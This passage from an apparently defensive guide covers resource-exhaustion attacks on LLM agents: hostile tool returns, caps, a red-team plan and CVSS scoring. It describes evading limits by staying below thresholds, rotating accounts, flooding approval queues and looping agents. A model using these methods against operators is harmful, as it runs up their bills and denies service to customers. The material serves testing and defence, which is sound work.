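| Deleting or compressing history | Repeated charges for old text | More calls and long answers |
| Detecting unusual use | Attacks that look unusual | Attacks that look like normal work |

Rate limits usually count requests, which is a poor measure of cost. At the online shop, 30 messages an hour can cost almost nothing or trigger $60 of parcel lookups. A spending limit of $2 an hour per customer would stop the $60 run without blocking customers whose messages cost almost nothing.

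Money limits also work better when they apply at several levels at once. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents with controlled permissions, charges each operation to the process that performs it and to every process above it, so an agent can't get more budget by starting sub-agents.

### Four limits in the host

Zhang, Xia and colleagues built four limits that the host checks before it makes another model call. They tested three versions:

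| What stops the session | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens in one call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens in the session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth in input since the last call, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| The same growth as a multiple of the first input, if it exceeds 2,000 tokens | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
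| Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in the session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost at list prices | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks to see when these limits would have stopped them. All three versions stopped all 41. The growth limit acted first in 40 of them. Without it, five of the six types of attack would have lasted two to four turns longer.

In live tests, the host stopped 23 of 25 hostile sessions before the next model call. The other two ended because the provider rejected their oversized requests. In a separate set-up using Mistral as the model provider, the host blocked all 10 hostile sessions and let all 20 normal tasks finish. Each normal task had only four steps, so these tests show little about longer tasks.

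The cost limit also leaves out the online shop's tool fees, because its formula counts only the model's input and output tokens. A parcel service that keeps returning a short "check again" message adds few tokens, but 15 lookups cost $1.50. The shop would have to add these fees to the total.

### Why replays aren't enough

In a replay, the hostile tool returns are already fixed, but a real attacker who notices that sessions end when a return adds 12,000 tokens can try 9,000 next time. The agent might also behave differently under a cap. *Trident* (2026), which limits how much untrusted data can influence an agent, also tested its caps by replay and calls the results an estimate, because an agent that can see its remaining budget might plan differently.

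Zhang, Xia and colleagues partly addressed this by writing seven sequences to test the moderate limits, most of them designed to avoid the growth limit. One sequence added 9,999 tokens at a time, just below the growth limit's threshold. The limit on input per call stopped it at the third turn, when it had cost $0.103. The most expensive sequence cost $0.105.

These seven sequences are more informative than the 41 recordings because they show what happens when an attacker gets past the growth limit. The cost limit doesn't depend on detecting an attack, and only calls already under way can take a session past it. But the researchers only calculated these results, and no attacker tried to beat the limits on a running agent.

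An attacker can also stay just below the cost limit and start more sessions. Ten thousand sessions at just under $0.10 each would cost almost $1,000, about seven times as much as the same number of ordinary ones.

### Normal work that the limits stop

A false positive is a normal session that a defence treats as an attack. The moderate growth limit produced two in 1,050 normal runs, or 0.19%. At that rate, a service with 5,000 sessions a day would stop about ten normal ones. If it had only one hostile session a day, more than 90% of the sessions it stopped would be normal.

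The limit on consecutive tool calls did much worse. In its moderate version, it stopped all 60 normal jobs that needed 8 to 12 steps. The researchers then changed it to act only when the history was also growing abnormally, and it stopped none of the 60. But they designed the new rule using those same jobs, so it still needs to be tested on new ones. The cost limit stopped seven of the 60.

A further test compared two spending rules on 24 longer tasks. The agent completed 13 with a fixed cap of $0.10. It completed 22 when the host raised the cap to $0.13 and then $0.16 after checking that the agent had made progress. The study can't separate the effect of checking progress from the effect of allowing more money.

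A lower cap can make useful work more expensive. The fixed cap stopped nine tasks, each after the agent had passed nine of its ten checkpoints, so the operator paid for most of the work and got no result. The average session cost less with the fixed cap ($0.099) than with the rising one ($0.113), but each completed task cost more, at about $0.18 compared with $0.12.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing history

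The host can also reduce the cost of each call by changing what it keeps from earlier tool returns. Zhang, Xia and colleagues compared three policies on two providers. One kept every tool return in full. Another kept only the latest return and replaced earlier ones with a short note of their source. The third replaced earlier returns with a summary of their facts, which the host produced by fixed rules without calling a model.

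Keeping everything raised the mean cost by 21% to 36% compared with the other policies. But on each provider, the agent completed only two of the 12 tasks that needed information from earlier returns when the policy was deletion. With compression, it completed 10 on one provider and 11 on the other.

The savings were typically only about a hundredth of a cent per session because the sessions were short. They would probably be larger with longer sessions or heavily padded returns. Compression by fixed rules also requires the host to know which facts matter, which is easy when the fact is a parcel's delivery date but much harder with a long contract. A tester should therefore include questions that depend on a small detail from an early document, and check whether the agent requests the document again when the detail is missing.

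### A budget for each step

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into steps before the agent starts and gives each step its own token budget. The budget is based on normal runs, and retrying the step doesn't renew it. If a step runs out, it can continue only with tokens from a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the job's total budget and allows three attempts per job. The host checks business records, such as an order database, to decide whether a step is complete.

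The researchers tested this on 127 customer-service and similar tasks. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash and no attack, the agent completed 76% of tasks with or without the defence and used almost the same number of tokens. The table shows the results for the strongest version of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Extra tokens prevented | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
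| 512 KiB of repeated text in a tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 96% | 3 percentage points lower |
| 128 KiB of text added to the history up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 65% | Fell from 57% to 43% |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 30% | Rose from 43% to 48% |

The "extra tokens" column compares each result with the same agent's token use without an attack. Chen and colleagues report reductions of 76.9%, 22.5% and 5.1% in total tokens, a measure that makes the defence look weaker against attacks that added little to the total.

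A simpler system might achieve the largest saving. The defence's limit on the size of tool results, which the undefended agent lacked, might alone have prevented most of the damage from the first attack, but the study didn't test it separately. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so they don't show what an attacker who knew the step budgets could do.

Across all strengths of the three attacks, task success rates were 55% to 64% with the recovery pool and 21% to 31% without it. A defence that only stops the agent can save tokens but still let the attacker make the task fail.

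### Protecting a shared server

An operator that runs its own servers can limit each customer's share of server capacity. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) describes a method that counts each customer's input and output tokens, weighted differently, and prioritises customers who have received less service. Sending more requests doesn't increase a customer's guaranteed share, though customers can still use capacity that nobody else needs. *Equinox* (2025) argues that token counts alone can't ensure fairness, because different measures of service and resource use can conflict.

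Fair sharing, like a per-user limit, is weak if accounts are easy to get. If ten customers and one attacker each have one account, the attacker gets an eleventh of a busy server, but an attacker with 90 accounts would get 90% of it.

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a reputation score to this kind of scheduling. The server compares each request's running time, memory use, processor use and length with those of normal requests. Users whose requests look abnormal get a lower score, wait longer and have a lower threshold for answer length. Once an answer passes that threshold, the server makes the model more likely to generate its end marker.

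In tests with six models and three existing attacks, the server usually completed more than four times as many normal requests per second as one that handled requests in order of arrival. Without an attack, it was faster on four of the six models, but on Llama 70B the same work took 67% longer.

The tests ran on local servers with attacks that didn't adapt to the defence. An attacker could adapt by exploiting the scoring rules, because new users start with a score that allows the longest answers, and users who lose that score gradually regain it by waiting. A tester should therefore rotate between several accounts and keep opening new ones.

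Other defences try to recognise hostile prompts before the model runs them. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with known attacks, searches it for known hostile passages, and then has a language model judge it. When an attack gets through, the system adds it to its collection of known attacks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was between 95 and 100 on four existing attacks. A simpler filter that looks for improbable text scored 96 to 99 on three of them, but only 37 on the fluent prompts from the *Crabs* attack.

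The comparison with known attacks took 97 milliseconds, the text search 63, and the model's judgement 1,600. Safety checks run by a model also cost money and take time. If a system caps them, it must either let an action through unchecked or halt once it reaches the cap.

Sivaroopan and colleagues call defending such systems against adaptive attackers an open problem. Zhang and colleagues found in their survey that most methods for reducing excessive reasoning aim to make normal use more efficient, not to resist attacks. Among these studies, the seven sequences that Zhang, Xia and colleagues wrote come closest to an adaptive test.

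### When the cap is the target

A hard spending cap limits the bill by making the service reject requests once the budget is spent, so an attacker who wants to shut the service down only has to use up the budget.

Suppose the online shop sets a hard cap of $300 a day and makes customers log in. Its 400 daily customers normally use $192 of model calls between them. An attacker who keeps 20 long chats open from one account, starting just after midnight, uses up the budget in about an hour. No customer can then use the agent for almost 23 hours.

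The shop could instead divide the budget in several ways:

| Budget | Most that one account can spend | What an attacker needs to shut out other customers |
|---|---|---|
| $300 shared by everyone | $300 | One account |
| $3 per user, with no total cap | $3 | Impossible through the budget, but the bill has no fixed maximum |
| $3 per user and $300 in total | $3 | 100 accounts at the start of the day |
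| $3 per user, with $60 for new accounts and $240 for established ones | $3 | 20 new accounts, which shut out only new customers |

Under the third arrangement, 37 of the attacker's 100 accounts spending $3 each would leave some customers without service by the end of the day, because normal customers leave only $108 unused. The fourth arrangement protects established customers as long as their own use stays below $240 and the attacker can't take over their accounts. Giving each of the 400 customers $0.75 would also keep the total at $300, but it would stop many more heavy users.

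Attackers can also exploit a spending cap on each session. If a normal task costs $0.09 and the cap is $0.10, a hostile tool only has to add slightly more than a cent to stop the task near its end. The shop still pays for the work, but the customer gets no answer.

Attackers can also exploit reservations that are much larger than actual use, because many simultaneous calls can tie up a shared budget. Unclear outcomes can have a similar effect. *Agent libOS* charges the maximum when it can't establish what an operation used, so a tester should check whether an attacker can use up a budget by making many operations time out.

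### A procedure for testing a cap

1. Measure normal use for several weeks, including the busiest days. Record the cost per session and per user, and separate different types of task. Include people who give the agent little detail. Smékal found that replacing a full specification with a plain description raised token use by 29.7%, so a tight cap could stop these users more often.

2. Choose a cap from part of the data. *Trident* set its information budgets at the 95th percentile of clean runs, the level that 95% of them stay below. A spending cap at that level would stop one normal session in twenty. Separate caps on ten steps could stop many more: if the steps' costs varied independently, 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of normal jobs would reach at least one cap. *Bounded Autonomy* reduces this problem by basing its budgets on the most expensive step in each training task.

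3. Apply the cap to the rest of the data and count the sessions and customers it would have stopped. Look at the heaviest legitimate users separately, because a small share of all sessions may be most of one customer's work. If none of 3,000 independent sessions reaches the cap, the true share is probably below 0.1%.

4. Run some of the affected tasks with the cap switched on. Check whether the agent saves its progress, tells the user what happened and avoids starting the same job again. A replay can't show any of this.

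5. Attack the system again, with full knowledge of the limits. Stay just below each one, spread the work over more sessions and accounts, and run several calls at once. Use only as many accounts as an outsider could realistically get. In one set of runs, try to maximise the bill. In another, try to make the host refuse normal customers.

6. Turn off each limit in turn on a test account and repeat the attacks. If nothing changes, another limit may have stopped the attack first, so try an attack that avoids that one. Record the largest loss per session and per day, and the number of normal requests that failed during the attack. If the operator then changes the cap, repeat both the count of normal users and the attacks, because a change that improves one result can worsen the other.

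## Running a red-team exercise on the deployed system

A spending cap can pass every test on a copy of the system and still fail in use, for example because its alert goes to an engineer who has left the company. A red-team exercise on the deployed system can find such faults.

### What only the running system shows

Different teams often set different limits on the same system, and settings that are reasonable separately can work badly together. Suppose the online shop's web developers set the browser to resend a message if it gets no answer within 30 seconds, while the agent team lets each job run for 120 seconds. When the agent slows down, a waiting customer's browser starts jobs at 0, 30, 60 and 90 seconds, so one question keeps four jobs running at once. The extra jobs add to the load that slowed the agent, so the overload may continue after the attacker has left. Neither team would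 find this problem by testing only its own part.

An exercise also shows what fails next. If a cap stops the shop's agent, many customers will ask for one of the three employees, so the attack on the budget will also take up staff time.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, is one of the few published studies in which testers tried to exhaust agents' resources in a live environment. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents, each running on its own virtual machine with 20 GB of storage.

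In one test, a researcher who didn't own the agents sent emails with attachments of about 10 MB each. The email server stopped working after about ten of them, and the agents didn't warn their owner. The attachments totaled roughly 100 MB, or 0.5% of one agent's storage, so the email must have had a smaller limit. A tester who checked only the free disk space would not have expected a problem.

The researchers also tried four times to trap agents in a loop. An agent that had to watch its files until they stopped changing finished after about three minutes, and a conversation between two agents about their projects ended after about six. But when a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages, they continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That many tokens would cost a few dollars at most, so an alert based on spending would probably have missed the loop.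 The researchers set up the loop on purpose, so the nine days don't show how long an owner would take to notice one.

An earlier false alarm is more informative about how people respond. A user was prompting two agents every few messages, and an owner who saw the agents replying to each other panicked and shut one down. The owner had noticed the activity quickly but misunderstood its cause, so an exercise should time noticing the activity and identifying its cause separately.

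Stopping an agent can be difficult too. During an argument with a researcher, one agent announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but replied again whenever somebody new addressed it. It had no way to block incoming messages. An emergency stop therefore has to work outside the agent, for example by suspending its host or its key.

*Agents of Chaos* was designed to find individual examples of failure, so it can't show how common these failures are. Scheduled jobs often failed to run, which may have hidden some of the waste that agents cause without prompting. The study also had no paying customers or on-call engineers, so it gives companies no response times to compare with their own.

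### Why live systems go untested

Professional red teams often concentrate on other harms. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 operations at Microsoft. It lists denial of AI service among the attacks it considers, but none of its five case studies tests this attack. Microsoft may have run such tests without publishing them.

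Much of their advice still applies to resource exhaustion. They start with the harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They attack whole systems with simple methods and also imitate ordinary users who cause a failure by accident. They recommend several rounds of attack and repair, because a repair such as a spending cap can create a new weakness.

Academic research offers little help with testing deployed systems. In their survey of resource consumption threats, Zhang and colleagues found that most methods need access to a model's internal workings, which makes commercial systems hard to study. They also found little analysis of how an agent's components, especially its memory, use resources.

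Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, often exclude attacks that drain resources. One version of Anthropic's bounty policy offers no rewards for denial of service, or for rate-limit problems at addresses that don't require a login. A 2024 version of OpenAI's security rules forbids testers to disrupt systems, harm the user experience or use other people's accounts without permission, though it doesn't name denial of service. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* does accept reports about evading bans and controls on automated use. A researcher could therefore report a way to get the accounts an attack needs, without running the attack itself.

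When Google's bounty program for AI products opened in October 2025, it covered some attacks that persistently deny service to another user. Amazon and Microsoft have long barred cloud customers from running their own denial-of-service tests, but have allowed simulated floods through approved companies. These rules change, so the tester should read the current version before each exercise and keep a dated copy.

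Bug bounty programs have good reasons to exclude denial-of-service attacks. A flood of requests can harm other customers, and the provider learns very little from a report that enough traffic slows a server down. A reward would also encourage many people to try it at once. But a blanket exclusion also discourages reports of a short request that uses hundreds of times as much of the victim's resources as the sender's, which a provider would want to know about. A researcher can often demonstrate that flaw with a few requests on their own account, so a bounty that accepted only such demonstrations would avoid most of the harm.

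The shop has to arrange its own exercise, because even a generous bounty wouldn't test its alerts and staff. Permission from one company doesn't cover another company's systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that its contractors and service providers run, and OpenAI requires tests of MCP risks to follow the terms of any third parties. The shop therefore needs the parcel service's consent, or a copy of the service to test instead.

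The testers' own tools may have restrictions too. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* prohibits denial-of-service attacks at every level of access, including the level for professional penetration testers. A team that wants to use Claude to prepare the exercise should first ask Anthropic whether an authorised test counts as an attack.

### Where to run it

| Place | What it can show | What it misses | Main risk |
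|---|---|---|---|
| A copy with production limits | Which limit acts first, and what happens at full load | Real customers, staff workload and settings that nobody copied | The copy may share a quota or a bill with production |
| A small slice of real traffic | How real customers react to delays and refusals | Failures that appear only at full scale | Some customers get worse service |
| Production | The whole response, including alerts and staff | Anything above the load that is safe to try | An outage or a large bill |

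Using all three in this order makes sense because testers can learn from the copy which loads are dangerous, then stay well below them in production.

For the second option, the operator sends some customers to separate servers with smaller limits and attacks only those servers. Smaller limits are reached by chance more often, even when traffic is reduced in proportion. The shop's customers normally use 10 of its 40 simultaneous calls. A tenth of them would use one of four on average, but if calls arrive at random, about 1.5% would find all four places taken even without an attack. With all the customers and all 40 places, this would almost never happen. The testers therefore need to measure how often the separate servers fill up without an attack first, or they may blame the attack for something that would have happened anyway.

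### Lessons from banks and failure tests

Banks already test their live systems under strict rules. TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank published in 2018, describes how testers should imitate a bank's likely attackers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes such tests compulsory for financial firms that regulators select, normally every three years. A small control team in the firm knows about the test and can halt it, but the staff who defend the systems aren't told. Afterwards, the testers and the defenders review the attack together.

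Under DORA's detailed rules, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. A long test also suits resource exhaustion, because a three-hour exercise is too short to show whether anyone would notice a slow drain. The shop could let a test account waste $2 a day for 12 weeks, or $168 in total, and see whether anybody asks about it.

The control team can also help testers who get stuck move on to the later stages of an attack. The shop could similarly lift one limit for the test accounts to see whether the next limit works. The main difference is that bank testers can often prove they have reached a payment system without stopping it. A test of resource exhaustion has to cause some of the actual harm, so it should start small.

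Engineers face the same problem when they deliberately break parts of a running system, a practice Netflix popularized as chaos engineering. They first write down what normal service looks like and what they expect the failure to do. Then they cause a small failure, with the test set to stop automatically if customers suffer. The shop can write a prediction for each step of its exercise, such as "with 20 hostile chats, customers wait less than 5% longer", and count a wrong prediction as a finding even if nothing breaks.

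### A sample plan

Suppose the shop now has a hard cap of $300 a day and an alert at $150. Its customers use $8 of model calls an hour. The testers use the long chats from the earlier example, which each cost $0.92 and last four minutes.

| Item | What the plan says |
|---|---|
| Written permission | The managing director signs for the shop. The model provider confirms that it accepts the load. A copy replaces the parcel service. |
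| Accounts | 20 test accounts with their own key |
| Spending ceiling | $175. The test script opens no new chats after $156, because 20 chats already running could add up to $18.40. |
| Automatic stop | The script stops if customers wait 20% longer than normal for three minutes, if more than 1% of their chats fail, or if the measurements stop arriving. |
| Who can halt it | The head of support, with the lead engineer as deputy. Both can stop the script and revoke its key without giving a reason. |
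| What staff know | The exercise will take place this month. Only the tester, the managing director and the two people who can halt it know when. |
| Clean-up | The tester deletes the accounts and key, stops leftover jobs, restores the normal cap and checks the usage records again the next day. |

The load then rises in steps:

| Time | Hostile chats open at once | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:20 | None, to measure normal service | $0 |
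| 10:20–10:30 | 2 | $4.60 |
| 10:30–10:40 | 5 | $11.50 |
| 10:40–10:50 | 10 | $23.00 |
| 10:50–11:00 | 20 | $46.00 |
| 11:00–12:00 | 5, until staff stop them | Up to $69.00 |
| 12:00–13:00 | None, to measure recovery | $0 |

The testers raise the number of chats in four steps to find the point at which customers start to suffer. If the automatic stop acts at ten chats, they have found that point and don't try 20. The long step afterwards uses fewer chats, so staff can have an hour to respond without the test using up its budget.

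The exercise costs up to $154.10, which would come out of the customers' $300 daily cap. Customers and testers together would have spent about $250 by noon, and the cap would shut customers out at about 6:15 p.m. The shop therefore raises that day's cap to $475 but leaves the alert at $150. Any test of the hard cap itself should run on the copy of the system.

The shop should first test the 20% rule without any hostile chats. If waiting times often rise by that much anyway, the exercise will stop for no reason, so the shop should measure over a longer period or choose a higher threshold. The head of support should also tell staff about the exercise if they are about to block real customers or call the police.

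During clean-up, the tester should also mark the test chats in the shop's records, so that nobody mistakes them for growing demand.

### Timing the response

The testers write down the time of each event, using the logs where possible. An imaginary result might look like this:

| Time | Event | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | The first hostile chat starts | |
| 10:55 | Total spending passes $150 | |
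| 11:07 | The alert arrives | |
| 11:15 | The on-call engineer reads it | Time to notice: 55 minutes |
| 11:28 | The engineer identifies the accounts responsible | Time to understand: 13 minutes |
| 11:33 | The engineer suspends them | |
| 11:36 | The last charge occurs | Time to stop: 8 minutes |
| 11:41 | Customers' waiting time returns to normal | Time to recover: 5 minutes |

About four-fifths of the test's spending happened before the engineer read the alert, so faster diagnosis would save little. An alert based on the rate of spending could have arrived much earlier, because at 10:50 the hostile chats began costing $276 an hour, more than 30 times the customers' normal rate.

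If the testers had kept all 20 chats open, total spending would have reached the normal cap of $300 at about 11:27, and the shop's agent would have closed to customers just before the engineer found the cause.

A single run tests only one engineer's response on one morning, so the shop should repeat the exercise at night, on a weekend and with a different person on call. The tester should also wait for the final bill before calculating the loss.

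### Testing how much work staff can absorb

The best-documented case of exhausted staff involves no known attacker. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations and a team of seven to handle security reports. In mid-2025, the team received about two reports a week, of which about a fifth were worthless text from AI models. curl's founder, Stenberg, estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report took three or four people 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Some of the team had only three hours a week for curl, so one report could use up all their time that week.

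An exercise should record when staff finish a case as well as when they first respond, because a quick reply can hide the burden on staff. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that somebody on the curl team answered within an hour on average, but assessing a report could take several days.

The project stopped paying for reports in February 2026, but reports kept arriving. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes about twice as many as in 2025. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, up from about 5% in mid-2025. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, recorded that the team received 18 reports within 24 hours on one Thursday in May, a national holiday. Two years earlier, that many had taken two months to arrive.

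By October, the project was receiving about ten reports a day during a particularly busy period, according to *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026). At the 2025 estimate of 1.5 to 12 hours each, ten reports would take 15 to 120 hours of work a day, while seven people working eight hours each have 56 hours. The work may take longer than estimated because better reports take more time to assess, according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

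A filter for false security reports would no longer help much. Stenberg writes in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that most reports were accurate but far too long. The team can't ignore them, because some describe real vulnerabilities. An attacker could probably exhaust such a team with accurate reports of trivial faults, and would be hard to tell from a helpful volunteer.

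The project's defences resemble those that protect computing capacity, and they have similar drawbacks. The project stopped accepting reports of flaws for all of July and delayed a release by two weeks, as *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced. This gave the team a rest, but anyone who found a serious flaw in July had to wait until August to report it. In October, the project also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes.

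*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the curl project now sends reports of low or medium severity to a public page, where more people can help, and keeps only serious ones private. The team could quickly classify over 90% of past submissions as below the serious level. Stenberg acknowledges that each report still takes as much work as before.

The shop can test its own staff in a separate exercise. Suppose its three employees can each handle five cases an hour, or 15 in total, and customers normally bring nine. Testers who add 12 cases an hour bring the total to 21, so the backlog grows by six an hour. After two hours, 12 cases are waiting. Once the test ends,

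recovery time = backlog / (capacity − normal arrivals) = 12 / (15 − 9) = 2 hours

One browser session could produce this load, since the shop accepts 30 messages an hour from each. The testers should increase the number of cases gradually and stop if a real customer waits longer than an agreed time. They should ask the employees afterwards how they coped, because people can keep a queue short for an afternoon by skipping breaks.

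Queues for human approval need a similar test. Many operators require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, but the agent can send requests much faster than a person can review them. If each request takes two minutes, one employee can check 30 an hour. A session that makes 600 tool calls an hour would need 20 employees if every call required approval.

A growing queue may also make staff approve requests without reading them properly. To measure this, the testers mix in requests that staff should refuse, connected to a dummy tool so that a wrong approval does no harm. They compare how often staff approve these requests when the queue is short and when it is long. They should also leave some requests unanswered to see what the host does. If it treats silence as approval, an attacker can get requests approved just by keeping staff too busy to answer.

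## Scoring findings and deciding whether the system passes

The person who has to fix a weakness often works in another team or company and wasn't there when the tester found it. They need to be able to repeat the attack and see how much compute, money or staff time they would lose to it.

### What a finding report contains

Suppose the tester discovers that the online shop's agent looks up any parcel number a visitor types into the chat, even one the shop never issued. The report could look like this:

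| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Path | Chat box → agent → parcel service, at $0.10 per lookup |
| Attacker's access | Any visitor, without logging in |
| Attacker's cost | An hour to write a script, then almost nothing |
| How to repeat it | Ten one-hour runs with lists of made-up numbers, on a copy of the parcel service; model version, settings and messages attached |
| Result | 360 lookups an hour on average, between 310 and 410 |
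| Victim's loss | $36 an hour for each browser session |
| Existing limits | 20 tool calls per message and 30 messages an hour; the spending alert covers only model tokens |
| Time to stop | Up to 30 days, when the invoice arrives |
| Proposed fix | Look up only parcels from the shop's own orders, and reuse each result for an hour |
| Owner | The team that maintains the host |
| Retest | Repeat the ten runs, then try real parcel numbers and several sessions at once; check that customers can still track parcels |

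The report should separate measurements from calculations and assumptions. Here the tester measured the lookups, calculated the $36 from the contract price, and assumed that somebody reads the invoice on the day it arrives. If the price changes, the owner can recalculate the loss without repeating the test.

The attached messages are a working attack, so only the people who need them should have access. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the document-service attack, withheld their attack material while companies were reviewing their reports. Luo and colleagues give the AgentDoS source code only to researchers who apply and pass a review.

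### How CVSS treats a drained budget

Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a scale from 0 to 10, to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains CVSS. The base score combines how easy an attack is with its effect on the confidentiality and integrity of data and on the availability of the system.

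CVSS 4.0, the current version, has three values for availability. According to CERT/CC's *Availability Impact*, "High" means that the attacker can deny access completely, either during the attack or permanently. "Low" means slower or interrupted service without a direct, serious consequence, and "None" means no effect. These categories are broad, so an attack that adds 5% to customers' waiting time and one that doubles it could both count as Low.

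Financial loss, such as a large bill, doesn't affect a score under the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS). FIRST's specification lists monetary losses among the factors that aren't part of CVSS, though it does count harm to other systems and to human safety.

The parcel attack gets the highest exploitability ratings in CVSS because it works over the internet and needs no login, special conditions or help from another user. But the attacker doesn't read or change any protected data, and the agent keeps answering customers, so the attack has no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Its base score is therefore 0.0, however large the bill.

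FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends that companies adjust base scores to their own circumstances. One adjustment, described in CERT/CC's *Availability Requirement*, reflects how badly a loss of availability would hurt the organisation. It doesn't help with the parcel attack, which causes no loss of availability. The US National Vulnerability Database publishes only base scores, so anyone who relies on them gets no adjustment.

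### Scoring the same finding by expected loss

An expected-loss score measures what CVSS leaves out:

expected loss per year = incidents per year × hours until the attack stops × loss per hour

If the attack starts on a random day and stops when the monthly invoice arrives, it lasts 15 days on average and costs 15 × 24 × $36 = $12,960. Nobody knows how often such an attack would happen. One incident every ten years gives an expected loss of $1,296 a year, and one a year gives $12,960, so the report should give a range. The frequency matters less when comparing fixes for the same finding, because it is usually similar for each.

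| Version of the shop | CVSS base score | Average lookup fees per incident |
|---|---|---|
| As the tester found it | 0.0 (none) | $12,960 |
| With a hard cap of $60 a day on lookups | 6.9 (medium) | At most $900 |
| With the proposed fix | 0.0 (none) | $36 for each real parcel number the attacker has |

The cap cuts the fees by at least 93%, but it raises the CVSS score because an attacker can now use up the day's allowance in 1 hour and 40 minutes, after which no customer can track a parcel until midnight. If the cap shut down the whole agent, the availability value would be High and the score would be 8.7. The report needs both the CVSS score and the fees, because a team that ranked findings only by CVSS would put the uncapped version last and might think the cap had made things worse, while one that looked only at fees would overlook the loss of tracking.

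For an attack through a tool, the loss per hour depends on how many sessions use that tool. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the 69 attacked sessions with list prices cost $0.82 on average, compared with $0.014 for nine ordinary sessions on a different task. If a company's agents used a hostile document service in 200 sessions an hour, a similar difference would add about $161 an hour, yet the attack could have a CVSS base score of 0.0.

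### Finding the right entry in MITRE's catalogue

A finding report can also name the type of attack, so that other teams can find similar cases. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has two main entries for resource exhaustion. *Denial of AI Service* covers slowing down or stopping a service with floods of requests or inputs that require a lot of useless computing. *Cost Harvesting* covers deliberately raising the victim's costs.

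In March 2026, MITRE divided Cost Harvesting into large numbers of simple requests, small numbers of expensive requests, and attacks that make an agent waste resources. The third type, which MITRE calls *Agentic Resource Consumption*, includes unnecessary tool calls and loops in which an agent keeps giving itself more work. Both the parcel finding and the document-service attack are of this type.

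MITRE separates Cost Harvesting from resource hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's computing for their own purposes. Stealing a key to get free access to a model is therefore resource hijacking.

MITRE rates Denial of AI Service as "Demonstrated" and Cost Harvesting only as "Feasible". It reserves its highest rating, "Realized", for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. These ratings describe the evidence for a technique, not how much damage it can do, so a low rating is a poor reason to postpone a fix.

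### Who has to fix it

Zhang and colleagues argue that the host has to control what happens to tool returns. A tool only supplies text and a provider only counts tokens, while the host has access to the task and the budget and controls further calls to the model.

They reported the problem to the model providers Mistral and Groq, the agent frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit. When the paper appeared, only the toolkit's maintainers had reached a decision. They closed the report, saying the problem was the host's job to handle, and pointed out that the toolkit itself doesn't send tool results back to the model.

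The limit belongs in the host, but many developers get most of their host from a framework, and none of the eight frameworks that Ye and Tan compared had a built-in cost budget. Framework maintainers could solve much of this problem by including a modest default budget that developers have to raise deliberately.

The AgentDoS reports led to more repairs, probably because each one described a specific fault in one product. One agent, with over 80,000 stars on GitHub, loaded every web page on a list into memory, and a visitor could put the same large page on the list a thousand times. Another kept every message and tool result in memory until the session ended. By default it sent none of this history to the model, so the model's context window didn't limit the history's size, and no change by the model provider would have helped. The developers of both agents confirmed the faults.

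A finding report should estimate how much normal work the proposed fix would stop. Luo and colleagues found that developers struggle to balance security with usefulness, because a strict download limit can stop an agent from finishing a literature review, and nobody can predict which files it will need later. Some fixes were still in progress when they submitted their paper.

A finding should go to whoever can stop the loss even if the other parts of the system fail. For a hostile tool, that is the team that maintains the host. For a stolen key, it is the account owner, who has to set a cap that the provider enforces. The operator pays the bill while a supplier considers a report, so it should add its own limit.

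### What a clean benchmark result is worth

A supplier may answer a finding by citing good results on public security benchmarks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* examined whether six of these benchmarks cover the known attacks on language models. Its four authors work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products and so benefits if companies worry about gaps in testing. However, they published their data and the instructions they gave the models.

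The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract attacks from 932 papers from 2023 to 2026. They merged duplicates into 2,521 groups of attacks and sorted these into a grid of four targets and six techniques. They then read the benchmarks' documentation and marked which of the 24 cells each benchmark tests.

The three main benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, together cover at most six cells, or 25% of the total. HarmBench covers up to four of these, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover the other two. The remaining three benchmarks cover no additional cells. None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption, the target that includes denial of wallet.

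The authors also checked for errors in their method:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Human review of 200 of the model's classifications | 92% correct (95% confidence interval: 87.4% to 95.0%) |
| Attacks that the model found in 13 papers | 76 of 85, with no false ones |
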